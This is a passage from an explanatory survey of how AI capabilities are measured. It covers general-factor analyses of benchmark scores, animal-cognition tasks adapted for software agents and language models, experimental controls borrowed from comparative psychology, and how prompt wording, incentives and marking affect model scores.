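Krakauer applied this kind of correction to the 19 real models by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and analysing what was left. Release date explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each benchmark's scores. After the trend was removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and the ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive and averaged 0.71. Shared progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't account for most of it.

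### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer also divided the models into periods and analysed four of the benchmarks within each:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

On this account, the factor peaked while every company followed the same approach of building larger models with more data. It then weakened as companies began to specialise and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 began to differ from models that rely more on stored knowledge.

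The fall to 64% is only suggestive, because the last period has four models. With so few, four unrelated benchmarks would still give a first component of about 60% on average. Krakauer found that even with seven models, shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in 20.

The fall from 92% to 80% has slightly more data behind it, but it could have happened without models specialising, because correlations shrink when the models being compared are more alike. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.90 across a wide range of models. Among a narrower group whose scores on one benchmark are half as spread out, the correlation drops to about 0.72, even though the link between the benchmarks hasn't changed. That drop is almost exactly the fall in the table. To show that models have specialised, a researcher would need to compare periods in which the models' scores are equally spread out.

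*Saturation* is the extreme case. Once all the leading models score between 95% and 97% on a benchmark, most of the remaining difference comes from luck or errors in the answer key, and the scores stop correlating with those on other benchmarks. Benchmark makers replace saturated tests with harder ones, so a general factor from 2023 and one from 2026 summarise different batteries. Human intelligence tests also need replacing, but over decades rather than months.

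### Removing model size

Model size could produce a general factor in the same way as time. If larger models do better on every benchmark, scores on different benchmarks will correlate across a sample that mixes small and large models. People have no published design figure, like a parameter count, that predicts their scores on most tests.

Kearns measured how much of the correlation between subtasks depends on model size. The 19 subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64 with one another. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across subtasks. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated.

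Kearns then asked whether the general factor simply reflected model size. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, and AI models' scores on it rose with their size. Kearns compared this with a new statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence test scores through an S-shaped curve. In this analysis no single factor dominated, and the three largest had 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the original factor was illusory.

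The results support that conclusion less clearly than they seem to, because the new model, unlike the ordinary one, both includes size and transforms the scores to fit the S-shaped curve. Kearns ran another version that transformed the scores but left size out, and its factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The split therefore happens even without size, and the transformation seems to be enough to cause it.

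Kearns also tested each method's predictions by hiding one subtask at a time. The method estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 subtasks, used the weaker 80% of results on the hidden subtask to fit how those results related to the capabilities, and then predicted the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Capabilities from Kearns's model | 1.16 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
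| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

Kearns's model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single subtask. The last row shows that results on other subtasks predict the result on a hidden one far better than size does, so size alone does not account for what the subtasks share.

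Controlling for network size can also remove real differences in general capability. Older children are better than younger ones at both reading and arithmetic, and a researcher who controls for age learns only whether the two skills go together among children of the same age. Similarly, if larger networks are better at everything, size is a cause of their general capability rather than an alternative explanation for it.

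Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Among 42 models with published sizes, Beaty and colleagues found that creativity correlated at 0.69 with the total number of parameters but only at 0.37 with the number used at one time. Many leading developers publish neither figure, so outsiders can't correct for model size when studying their models.

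### Why scores might correlate

At least five explanations could account for the positive correlations, alone or together:

| Explanation | Why scores would correlate |
|---|---|
| Common mechanism | Nearly all these models use the same basic design, the transformer, and learn by predicting text. A better way of processing text could help on every benchmark. |
| Overlapping skills | Each benchmark needs many small skills, and any two benchmarks share some of them. |
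| Shared data | Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text. A model with more or better text learns more law and more chemistry. |
| Scale | Larger networks trained with more computing power do better on most tasks. |
| Broad improvement | Developers know which benchmarks people will compare and try to raise all of them. |

Overlapping skills can produce a general factor without any general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this argument about human intelligence in 1916. Suppose there are 100 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and each benchmark draws on a random 70 of them. Two benchmarks then have 49 skills in common on average, and their scores correlate at 49/70, or 0.7. No skill in this example helps with every benchmark, yet the correlation is close to what Ilić and Gignac found.

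Shared training data can cause a positive correlation between test scores only if models differ in how much of it they saw, how good it was, or how well they learned from it. If every model had trained on exactly the same text, the text could not explain why some models do better than others.

Krakauer looked for evidence of a mechanism by removing the first component and checking which benchmarks were still correlated. A hard mathematics benchmark and a hard science benchmark formed one pair, and school arithmetic and programming formed another. School arithmetic and hard science were negatively correlated, about equally strongly in two successive periods, but the correlation between hard mathematics and hard science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer calls the results mixed. Each period included only seven models.

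Most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, and Krakauer takes this to mean that models gain one capability at the expense of another. But when five benchmarks load about equally on a component, removing it leaves scores that add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others. This alone makes the average correlation about −0.25. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though which benchmarks pair up may still be informative.

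Experiments could separate the explanations better than any table of existing scores. A developer could train models of several sizes on the same text, or models of one size on different text, and see which correlations remain. They could also train a model on one skill and check whether unrelated skills improve. Such experiments might find a pattern like the one in the study by Burnell and colleagues, where instruction-tuned models were better at reasoning but worse at text prediction. But those models also differed from the others in size and maker, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning.

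### What counts as an individual?

Many language models are derived from others, so a study of 4,395 models has fewer than 4,395 independent subjects, whereas a study of 99 chimpanzees has 99. It is hard to say how many fewer. Anyone can download an open model, train it briefly on new examples, and publish the result under a new name, or merge two existing models by combining their parameters. The leaderboard that Kearns used listed 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures.

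Ilić and Gignac place models on a continuum of uniqueness. New designs trained from scratch are at one end, followed by substantially retrained models, lightly adjusted models, and finally near-copies and clones. The boundaries are fluid, and there is no accepted rule for when a model counts as a new individual.

They started with 3,862 models and removed those with nearly identical scores, along with some that had disappeared from the website. This left 2,415. They then treated two models as too similar if both had the same number of parameters and their names differed by at most 20 single-character edits, which cut the sample to 591. A model's name is weak evidence of how its developer made it, but the results were much the same for the larger samples.

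Duplicating every model in a sample leaves the correlations between benchmarks unchanged but makes them look more precise than they are. Suppose ten unrelated models give a correlation of 0.5 between two benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.86, so the true correlation could be zero. If we add 99 copies of each model, the correlation is still 0.5 and we have no new information, but software that counts 1,000 subjects reports an interval from 0.45 to 0.55.

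Running the same model again gives a repeat measurement, which is useful for checking reliability, but not a new subject either. Haznitrama and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro three times on the easier picture version of the box-searching task. Its average score was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.38. A model can therefore be very consistent on long text benchmarks and erratic on other tasks.

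Tools make it even harder to decide what counts as one subject. A model with a calculator and a web browser may do well on tasks it fails without them. Krakauer argues that intelligence belongs to the combination of a system and its tools, in people as well as in AI. On that view, one set of parameters could be part of several subjects, depending on which tools researchers connect to it.

The population of language models is also unusual. Findings from a sample of people can apply to other people because the sample represents a wider population. But language models are products, and companies may release only those that did well in internal tests, as Kearns points out. Each new model is an attempt to improve on earlier ones. A general factor found in one year's models therefore might not hold for the next year's, because a single company could weaken it by releasing a family of narrow specialists.

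### What remains of the general factor

The correlations have remained positive after each correction researchers have tried. They averaged 0.71 after Krakauer removed the trend over time and 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. An average of 0.48 is about the same as the average correlation between tests in people, although the tests are different. With 19 subtasks, it still gives a first component that explains about 51% of the variance, compared with 66% before the correction. Neither study corrected for time, size and family resemblance together, and doing so might lower the average further.

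This supports using a single number to rank a wide range of models. It also means many benchmarks are partly redundant, so a few well-chosen ones would give nearly the same ranking. It doesn't show that the number measures a single ability inside each model.

The number is also too imprecise for close comparisons. In the sample of 591 models, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A general factor that explains 66% of the variance reduces the typical error in predicting a model's score on one test from 20 points to about 12. That is enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but a buyer choosing between two leading models for a particular job may be comparing scores only three or four points apart.

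## Do tasks that test an ability in animals test the same ability in software?

Factor analysis can show that two tests rank models in the same order, but not what either test measures in the models. The problem is easy to see with tests from animal research, because researchers designed them for subjects with bodies, senses and a life history.

### What an animal test takes for granted

A researcher who hides food under one of three cups relies on many facts about the animal without checking them. Few of these facts carry over to software:

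| What the test takes for granted | In an animal | In software |
|---|---|---|
| A body and senses | Every healthy chimpanzee can see the cups and reach for one | Designers decide whether the program receives a picture, a grid of symbols or its own speed as a number, and how it moves |
| Memory | Members of a species have similar limits | A program may keep a complete record of the trial or only the last few observations |
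| A developmental history | Every individual grew up among solid objects that go out of sight | A program may know objects only from text, or from a few million steps of a simulation |
| An unfamiliar task | The animal has never met the apparatus | The training text may describe the experiment and its solution |
| Few other ways to succeed | Researchers know the usual shortcuts, such as smelling the food, and can block them | The shortcut may be one that no animal would use |

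Moving from a physical body to a virtual one can change what a task tests, even within one species. In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues (2022) gave children a computer-game version of a classic task in which the subject drags a reward closer with a string or hook. Human infants solve the physical task at about 42 weeks, but the children, aged 6 to 10, did poorly on the virtual one, so it evidently required something that the physical task did not. The game had no "pull" action, and the hook was so large that a player could not see the whole scene at once.

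### One score with two meanings

*Measurement invariance* is the condition that a score means the same thing in two groups of subjects. Under the item response formula, a child and a program with the same capability must have the same chance of passing each item.

Suppose a child and a program are equally good at keeping track of hidden objects, each with a capability of 3. On an item at demand level 2, the child's chance of success is 73%. The program has clumsy controls that make every item one unit harder, so its chance is 50%. A researcher who applies the children's demand levels to the program's results will underestimate its capability as 2. The researcher could also overestimate a program's capability. If training on text that explains how to solve such tasks makes every item one unit easier, a program with a capability of 2 will score as well as the child and be rated 3.

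Researchers can't detect either error from the results on these items, because a less capable program gets the same results as an equally capable one that faces harder items. A mismatch that affects only some items is easier to find, because children and programs with the same total score will pass different items. Researchers need extra items to find a mismatch that affects every item equally, and these must require the same movements but no tracking of hidden objects.

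### Children, trained agents and language models in one arena

The Animal-AI Testbed has 900 tasks in ten levels, with 300 tests in three variants each. Its makers adapted almost all of the tasks from published animal experiments and kept them secret during the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics. Developers knew which objects could appear in the arena but not how they would be arranged in the tests. Burden and colleagues later profiled the competition's entrants.

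Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues chose 40 of the tasks, four from each level, and compared 52 children with 30 of the agents entered in the competition. The children averaged 61% of the available points and the agents averaged 34%. At least six children solved each task.

In *A Little Less Conversation, a Little More Action, Please* (2024), Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues then gave the same 40 tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each. Both sets of results are now out of date, but they show what can go wrong when different kinds of subject take the same test.

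| Level | What the subject has to do | Children against the 30 agents | Language models in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reach a reward in the open | No significant difference | Passed some tasks |
| 2 | Choose the better reward | No significant difference | Passed some tasks |
| 3 | Get around walls and up ramps | Children better; no agent reached the average pass mark | Very low |
| 4 | Avoid danger zones | Children better | Very low |
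| 5 | Search mazes; infer where a reward must be | Children better | Occasional passes |
| 6 | Repeat earlier tasks with new colours and shapes | Children better; no agent reached the average pass mark | Occasional passes |
| 7 | Keep going when the lights go out | Children better | Close to zero |
| 8 | Find rewards that have gone out of sight | Children better; no agent reached the average pass mark | Occasional passes |
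| 9 | Compare numbers of rewards | Children better; no agent reached the average pass mark | Close to zero |
| 10 | Use objects as tools | Children better; no agent reached the average pass mark | Close to zero |

The children and the agents took the test under different conditions. The children had twice as long, because adults in a pilot study couldn't finish several tasks in the agents' time. The agents received their speed as numbers, while the children had to read theirs off a display as they steered. This may explain why the two best agents beat the average child on some of the tasks with the lights out. The children's results were also more clearly related to their experience of video games than to their age, so the battery may have measured gaming skill along with reasoning.

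The language models struggled most with the controls. They moved by writing short scripts, such as "turn 45 degrees and go forward ten steps", and saw only one image after each script finished, so a model could turn past a reward without seeing it. Models also often steered slightly wide of a reward and had to come back for it, which used up some of the 30 scripts they were allowed per task. Including an example solution in the prompt made no notable difference on the first three levels.

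Mecattaf and colleagues accept that, on some tasks, steering may have been harder than the thinking. If so, the low scores at level 8 are weak evidence of whether the models could keep track of hidden objects.

### Newer models on rodent tasks

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) rebuilt nine rodent experiments as maps made of text symbols and gave them to 13 language models. The prompt did not explain any of the tasks, so the models had to discover the goals from the rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7% of the time, compared with 38.0% for random moves and about 78.9% for rodents.

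This result does not show that the model has surpassed rodents at the abilities the experiments were meant to test. The rodent figure is an estimate, based on published learning curves, of how animals perform after several training sessions. The scoring method also raises the models' scores. Each model saw every task in three views, and only its best view on each task counted. With ten attempts per view, a model that succeeded half the time in every view would average about 63%. According to Bugaud, using only the overhead map lowers scores by roughly 5 to 15 points, which would put Opus 4.7 between about 72% and 82%.

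One task, the Morris water maze, also lost its original purpose when it was converted to text. In the maze, a rodent has to learn where a platform is hidden under the water. The text version marks the platform on the map with a symbol, so a simple route-planning program that could read the map passed every time without learning the location.

Bugaud also varied the interface for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its success rate ranged from 20% to 57% depending on how many past observations it saw, how many moves it chose at once and how the prompt was worded. Bugaud concludes that the scores describe a model together with its interface.

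The same problem arises with robots. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents in the physical world, reports that changes to the interface raised one robot-control score from 29.7 to 50.3. The changes included keeping the episode's whole history, adding depth estimates and removing the limit on the number of decisions. With a suitable interface, a frontier model succeeded in 92.1% of 800 episodes on a set of robot tasks that depend on memory, against 60.8% for the best trained system on the leaderboard.

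### Controls against false success and false failure

Comparative psychologists have studied unfamiliar kinds of subject for over a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) want AI researchers to adopt the methods of comparative psychology to avoid crediting a system with a capability it lacks or denying it one it has.

Melanie Mitchell makes similar recommendations in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 lecture. She advises researchers to watch for their tendency to see human traits in machines, design controls for rival explanations, and vary the test items. She also advises them to ask how a system reaches its answers, separate competence from performance, and study its errors.

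#### False success

The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the questioner's face was hidden. The horse was reading facial expressions to know when to stop tapping.

Finding the right control can take many rounds of experiments. In a 2007 study, infants watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third puppet push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When the group made the puppet bounce in both kinds of scene, the preference disappeared. The original study's lead researcher challenged the 2012 result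 in 2015, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference. Mitchell says AI evaluations rarely go through this kind of dispute.

Asking solvers to explain their answers can reveal that some correct answers were reached without understanding the idea being tested. Mitchell's group gave people and three AI models puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. When their grids were correct, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and the models about 70%. Because the models received the colours as code numbers, they sometimes proposed rules about the numbers rather than the colours. A score based only on correct grids would overstate how well such a model understood the idea behind the puzzle.

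#### False failure

Researchers first concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects, because dogs failed a test in which an experimenter moved a reward inside a container and left the reward behind a screen. Later work showed that the container distracted the dogs. Tests without this distraction suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz compare this with arithmetic in language models. Models process text in chunks, and the way a long number is split can make addition awkward. Models that seemed unable to add large numbers did much better when researchers reduced this problem.

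A test can also miss a capability because of the kind of answer it requires. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants under about nine months don't know that hidden objects still exist, because they don't search for them. Later researchers argued that much younger infants know this but may be unable to remember the object or coordinate a search. Similarly, children trace paths and complete patterns before they can describe what they are doing, so a test that accepts only words may underestimate what a subject can see. *BabyVision* (2026), a set of visual tasks that young children can solve, therefore includes a version in which models answer by producing images.

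### One hidden-object task and its controls

Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rebuilt an experiment on chicks in the Animal-AI arena. A reward rolls from the centre to one side and disappears behind a wall, and the subject has to go and get it. Success alone would prove little, so the researchers compared several conditions:

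1. *Basic tasks* check that the subject can steer, avoid danger and collect a reward.
2. *Visible-reward tasks* keep the layout and the rolling reward but leave the reward in view, like the control items in the blind test by Burden and colleagues.
3. *Hidden-reward tasks* add the need to keep track of an object that is out of sight.
4. *Blackouts* turn the lights off while the reward is still equally far from both sides. Going to where the reward was last visible no longer works.
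5. *A second hidden-reward task* has no walls to hide behind. The reward drops into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in a grid, which defeats the strategy of searching behind the largest wall.
6. *A memoryless program* approaches any reward it sees and steers around walls, but remembers nothing. Its score shows how far a subject can get without object permanence.

The study tested 30 children aged 4 to 7 and ten agents. The agents used two learning methods, PPO and Dreamer-v3, with five training programmes for each method.

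| Subject | Chick task, reward visible | Chick task, reward hidden | Grid task, reward visible | Grid task, reward hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 71% | 68% | 71% | 69% |
| Memoryless program | 68% | 49% | 58% | 4% |
| Dreamer 3 | 41% | 21% | 70% | 6% |
| Dreamer 4 | 27% | 25% | 21% | 6% |
| Random movement | 7% | 3% | 9% | 3% |

The memoryless program passed almost half the hidden-reward items in the chick task. Without this program as a baseline, a researcher might have compared a score of 49% with the 3% for random movement and concluded that the subject had object permanence. The grid task reveals the program's lack of memory, because its success rate falls from 58% to 4% when the reward goes out of sight.

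The visible-reward tasks help narrow down why Dreamer 3 scored 6% on hidden rewards. It scored 70% when it could see the reward in the grid, as well as the children did, so poor steering is unlikely to be the cause. However, its training included all the visible-reward tasks, so the 70% may reflect practice on those layouts.

Dreamer 4 did equally well on visible and hidden rewards in the chick task, the pattern expected from object permanence. But it had practised on 300 hidden-reward tasks, and the memoryless program did almost twice as well. Only the children maintained their success rate across both tasks. Their baseline is less certain than the agents' because each child had two visible-reward items per task, while the agents took hundreds.

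### Had the subject met the test before?

Animal researchers can closely control what a subject has experienced. *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* describes a laboratory that hatches chicks in darkness and raises them in rooms with video screens, so that the experimenters control all the light that reaches their eyes. Outsiders can't check what a commercial language model was trained on, because its training text may include almost anything on the internet. The Animal-AI tasks were secret in 2019, but their makers published them after the competition.

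Even a prompt that leaves out the rules can help a model trained on text about similar experiments. Bugaud tells the model in the prompt that it is in a behavioural experiment, and the maps resemble famous rodent mazes. The model's training data may include an explanation of what an eight-arm maze is for, which a rat has to discover.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of familiarity in *COGGYM*, a collection of psychology experiments for people and models. They showed models the materials of 175 published experiments and asked for the papers' titles. Gemini 3.1 Pro named 29 correctly and Claude Opus 4.7 named 5. Models did not match human answers significantly better on experiments whose titles they recalled more closely. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can learn from a paper, or from similar ones, without being able to reproduce its title.

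Changing the items is a stronger check. Earlier GPT models did well on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and the models the same puzzles with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse, so the models' skill was less general than their original scores suggested.

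### Hard tasks passed, easy tasks failed

A graded scale needs items to have roughly the same order of difficulty for every subject. In the Animal-AI study, the children's scores generally fell from level 1 to level 10, with a rank correlation of −0.82 between level and score, while the agents' correlation was only −0.38 and not significant. Ten levels are too few to prove that the agents' scores were unrelated to difficulty, but the children's scores clearly followed the order of the levels more closely.

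The two best agents, ironbar and Trrrrr, had overall scores within 0.2% of each other but often succeeded on different tasks. Ironbar passed a task in which waiting led to a better reward, but failed a version in which the lights went out. Trrrrr failed the first and passed the second, so neither agent's success is good evidence of a general ability to wait. Trrrrr also passed one maze and failed another that differed only in whether the agent or the reward started inside a Y-shaped fence.

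Newer systems still produce uneven results. In CheeseBench, Opus 4.7 passed every trial of the radial arm maze, in which the subject has to remember which arms it has already searched. But most of the leading models passed only 10–40% of trials in the shuttle box, where they had to learn to move to the other compartment at a signal. A basic learning program passed all the shuttle-box trials and none of the spatial mazes. The leading models' failures may reflect caution about moving rather than an inability to learn.

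*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) gives a more recent example. Claude Opus 5.5 solved a simulated problem in archaeological dating but failed all eight tasks that required it to sit down. A person who could date artefacts would almost certainly know how to sit down. However, the archaeology result comes from a single task.

These reversals mean that a demand level taken from children or animals may not apply to software. Graded scales for software are still possible, but researchers can instead describe each item by its separate demands, as in measurement layouts.

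### Can a theory of human abilities apply to language models?

Reddy (2025), in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, argues that Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory can't be applied to language models. CHC theory is the hierarchy of human abilities on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their AGI score. Reddy tested leading models on four of its broad abilities and marked each answer twice, once giving credit only for an exact match with the expected answer and once using a language model to judge whether the answer contained the right idea.

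All eight models scored 100% by exact match on crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge), but the judge's scores ranged from 25% to 62%. Reddy estimates the odds of eight models getting identical perfect scores on 50 questions by chance at about 1 in 10<sup>120</sup>, and concludes that applying the human framework to models leads to absurdity.

That calculation assumes that the models answer by tossing a coin. If each model had a 99.9% chance of answering each question correctly, all eight would get perfect scores 67% of the time. Adults would also all get perfect scores on questions as easy as naming the capital of France. This is a ceiling effect, which means that the questions are too easy to rank these subjects. Adding harder questions would fix it.

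The disagreement between the two marking methods is a different problem and points to an error in the marking. An answer that exactly matches the expected one must contain the right idea, so the judge should have accepted it. The paper's own example shows the opposite disagreement, in which a long answer about Paris fails the exact match but the judge accepts it. The abstract also says both that exact-match scores on crystallized knowledge approached zero and that they were all 100%.

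The IQ scores in the paper have similar problems. The judge gave Claude 3 Opus higher marks than Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet Claude's IQ came out as 85 and Gemini's as 121. A second formula gave Gemini an IQ of 81. The two marking methods correlated at 0.69, 0.36 and 0.33 on three of the abilities. On the fourth, one set of scores was all 100%, so it couldn't correlate with anything. Reddy stresses that the overall correlation was only 0.175, but flawed marking in one study can't show that measurement is impossible.

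Reddy's argument about differences in design is more serious. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, while a language model can process its whole prompt in parallel. Remembering seven digits is close to people's limit, so a test of it distinguishes between them, but it may reveal nothing about a model. CHC theory also groups abilities by how people's scores correlate, and such groupings did not fit the language models that Ilić and Gignac studied.

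The theory can still suggest abilities worth testing, but a high vocabulary score doesn't support the same conclusions about a model's other abilities as it would about a person's. Reddy goes further and suggests that no mind can fully evaluate one that works on different principles. But a capability scale only has to predict which tasks a system will pass, and comparative psychologists make such predictions about animals very unlike themselves.

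### Tests built for both kinds of subject

Researchers can build one version of a test for both people and models instead of adapting a human test later. CogGym stores each experiment in a standard format, and software turns it into a web page for human participants and a matching prompt for models. A researcher compares the result with the original experiment and corrects any differences. The first release contains 258 experiments from 100 papers, and Wu and colleagues ran them on 50 models.

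They measured how much of the variation in people's average answers a model's answers could account for:

| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the human participants predicting the other |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 59% | 93% |
| Images | 58% | 95% |
| Video | 43% | 92% |

The last column shows that the human answers are consistent enough that noise in them explains little of the gap. Converting the experiments to the new format could still have distorted them. To check, Wu and colleagues ran 15 of the converted experiments on 521 new participants, whose answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original human answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers accounted for 62%. Most of the model's shortfall therefore seems to reflect a real difference from people, at least in those experiments.

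CogGym measures how closely a model resembles people, not how capable it is, so a model that reasoned better than people could match them less well. Wu and colleagues found no sign of this in the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, where people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, but 11 experiments are too few to rule it out. Many of the other experiments ask for judgements with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so they can't be used to place a model on a scale of ability.

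*LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which compares models with children, points out that researchers usually test children's understanding of other people's beliefs with picture books, but test language models with text alone. A difference in scores could therefore come from the format. Presenting the task in the same way to both groups removes this source of doubt, but they may still succeed in different ways.

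One way to check is to see whether changing a task affects animals and software alike. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four multimodal models take behavioural experiments through the kind of screen that human participants use, and under the same time pressure. They looked for each experiment's signatures, the characteristic patterns it produces in people's responses. Models could finish an experiment without reproducing its signatures, so completing a task is not enough to show that it tested the same ability.

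## What takes the place of motivation when the subject is software?

An animal that ignores a puzzle gets the same score as one that can't solve it, so researchers have to check that an animal wants to succeed before they draw conclusions from its failures. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) lists three preconditions for a fair test: senses good enough to perceive the apparatus, the motor skill to handle it, and enough motivation to take part and pay attention. Comparing only closely related species helps with the first two but much less with motivation.

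### How motivation changes animals' scores

The studies that Schubiger and colleagues review suggest that emotion and motivation affect scores mainly through attention. Long-tailed macaques that reacted for longer to a loud noise, a sign of anxiety, were worse at noticing that the rewarded choice had switched. Bolder chimpanzees and orangutans did better on some physical tasks in the Primate Cognition Test Battery, but not on the social ones. Shyer ruffed lemurs did better on the social tasks. Boldness made no difference in baboons or long-tailed macaques, so no single correction for boldness would suit every species.

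Motivation can also fade during testing. In one memory study, marmosets took a very easy version of the task, with no delay, before and after a series of sessions with delays. They beat chance both times but did worse the second time, probably because they had lost interest. If the longest delays in such a study always came last, this loss of interest would look like forgetting.

Better rewards don't always help. Capuchins and squirrel monkeys were better at choosing the larger of two amounts when the food was higher quality. But baboons and long-tailed macaques did better choosing between piles of inedible tokens than between piles of raisins. Schubiger and colleagues suggest that attractive food makes an animal more motivated but also tempts it to grab before comparing the amounts.

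The number of options matters as well. With two cups, an animal that picks at random still gets food half the time. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did better on a memory task with nine containers, where a random choice is right only 11% of the time. Parrots that took the Primate Cognition Test Battery performed at chance on most tasks, and many seemed to choose randomly when there were only two options.

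### How shared motivation can imitate general intelligence

An animal that is strongly motivated by food will tend to do better on every task that rewards it with food. Suppose that five tasks require five unrelated abilities, but motivation accounts for 20% of the variance in scores on each. Every pair of tasks then correlates at 0.20, which is enough to produce a general factor and close to the average that Poirier and colleagues found in real studies. Motivation may not be the cause in those studies (in mice, fear and anxiety did not explain the general factor), but a shared influence this small could produce such correlations.

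Researchers can try to remove the influence of motivation statistically. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025) describes a field study of Australian magpies that used each bird's body condition to adjust for differences in motivation. This correction works only to the extent that body condition tracks motivation. If the two shared half their variance, the adjustment would lower the correlation in the example from 0.20 to 0.11, when the true value is zero.

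The test procedure gives better control over motivation. In one study, male marmosets were more easily agitated than females and often watched their surroundings instead of the apparatus. The experimenters let the animals leave when they lost interest, stopped sessions according to fixed rules and excluded trials in which an animal wasn't paying attention. The males then scored about as well as the females. Schubiger and colleagues conclude that motivation is a minor problem if experimenters test only attentive animals that have a reason not to guess.

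These controls rely on visible signs of agitation, which software does not give. When a marmoset is agitated, the hair on its tail stands up, it gives alarm calls, and it avoids the apparatus.

### Trained agents and instructed models

Some software learns from rewards. During training, an agent in a simulated arena receives points for certain outcomes, and the training process adjusts it to earn more of them. But testers usually stop this adjustment before the test, so a bigger reward during the test would not improve the agent's performance. That performance depends on the behaviour the agent has already learned, which may serve a different goal from the tester's.

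For example, suppose every training arena has a green ball at the end of a corridor. An agent could earn full points by learning to run to the end. If a test puts the ball halfway along, the agent might run past it, even though it can see and steer well. A researcher who assumed the agent was after the ball would underestimate both abilities. Including items in which reaching the ball and reaching the end of the corridor require going to different places would reveal the mistake.

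Language models follow written instructions, so a tester can tell them what to do. They don't get hungry or full, and promising them rewards seems to make little difference. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting the zeros in a table. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy, and neither did asking the models to behave like human participants.

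Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, tried eight additions to the prompt, including a $1,000 tip and a threat to punch the model. Across five models and two difficult benchmarks, the additions mostly had small average effects on scores. The main exception was a story about a mother who needed cancer treatment, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash’s score on one benchmark by nearly 10 points.

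One addition, an imaginary email warning of the model's shutdown, lowered some scores sharply. The two Gemini Flash models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) argues that a prompt both specifies a task and influences which task the model infers. The closest counterpart to an unmotivated animal may therefore be a model doing a different task from the one the tester intended.

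### What else changes a language model's score?

#### Wording and marking

Studies have often found that rewording a question changes a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of this comes from the marking. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt formats. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% when software marked it by which option the model rated most probable. When another language model read the written answers and judged them, the standard deviation across formats fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. (The paper gives a range of 17 points for the second method, but this is impossible with such a small standard deviation and may be a slip for 1.7.)

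The rankings of four open models on this test also became more stable across formats. The average correlation between rankings in different formats was 0.30 with the first method and 0.92 with the second, so much of the apparent instability in the models' ability came from the marking.

Some sensitivity to format remained when people marked the answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, only 52% of the sampled questions got the same verdict in all 12 formats, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge.

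#### Repeated attempts

A language model can give different answers to the same question on different attempts. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times. The share of questions it passed depended on the standard:

| Standard | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| Right in all 100 attempts | About 30% |
| Right in at least 90 | About 36% |
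| Right in at least 51 | About 47% |

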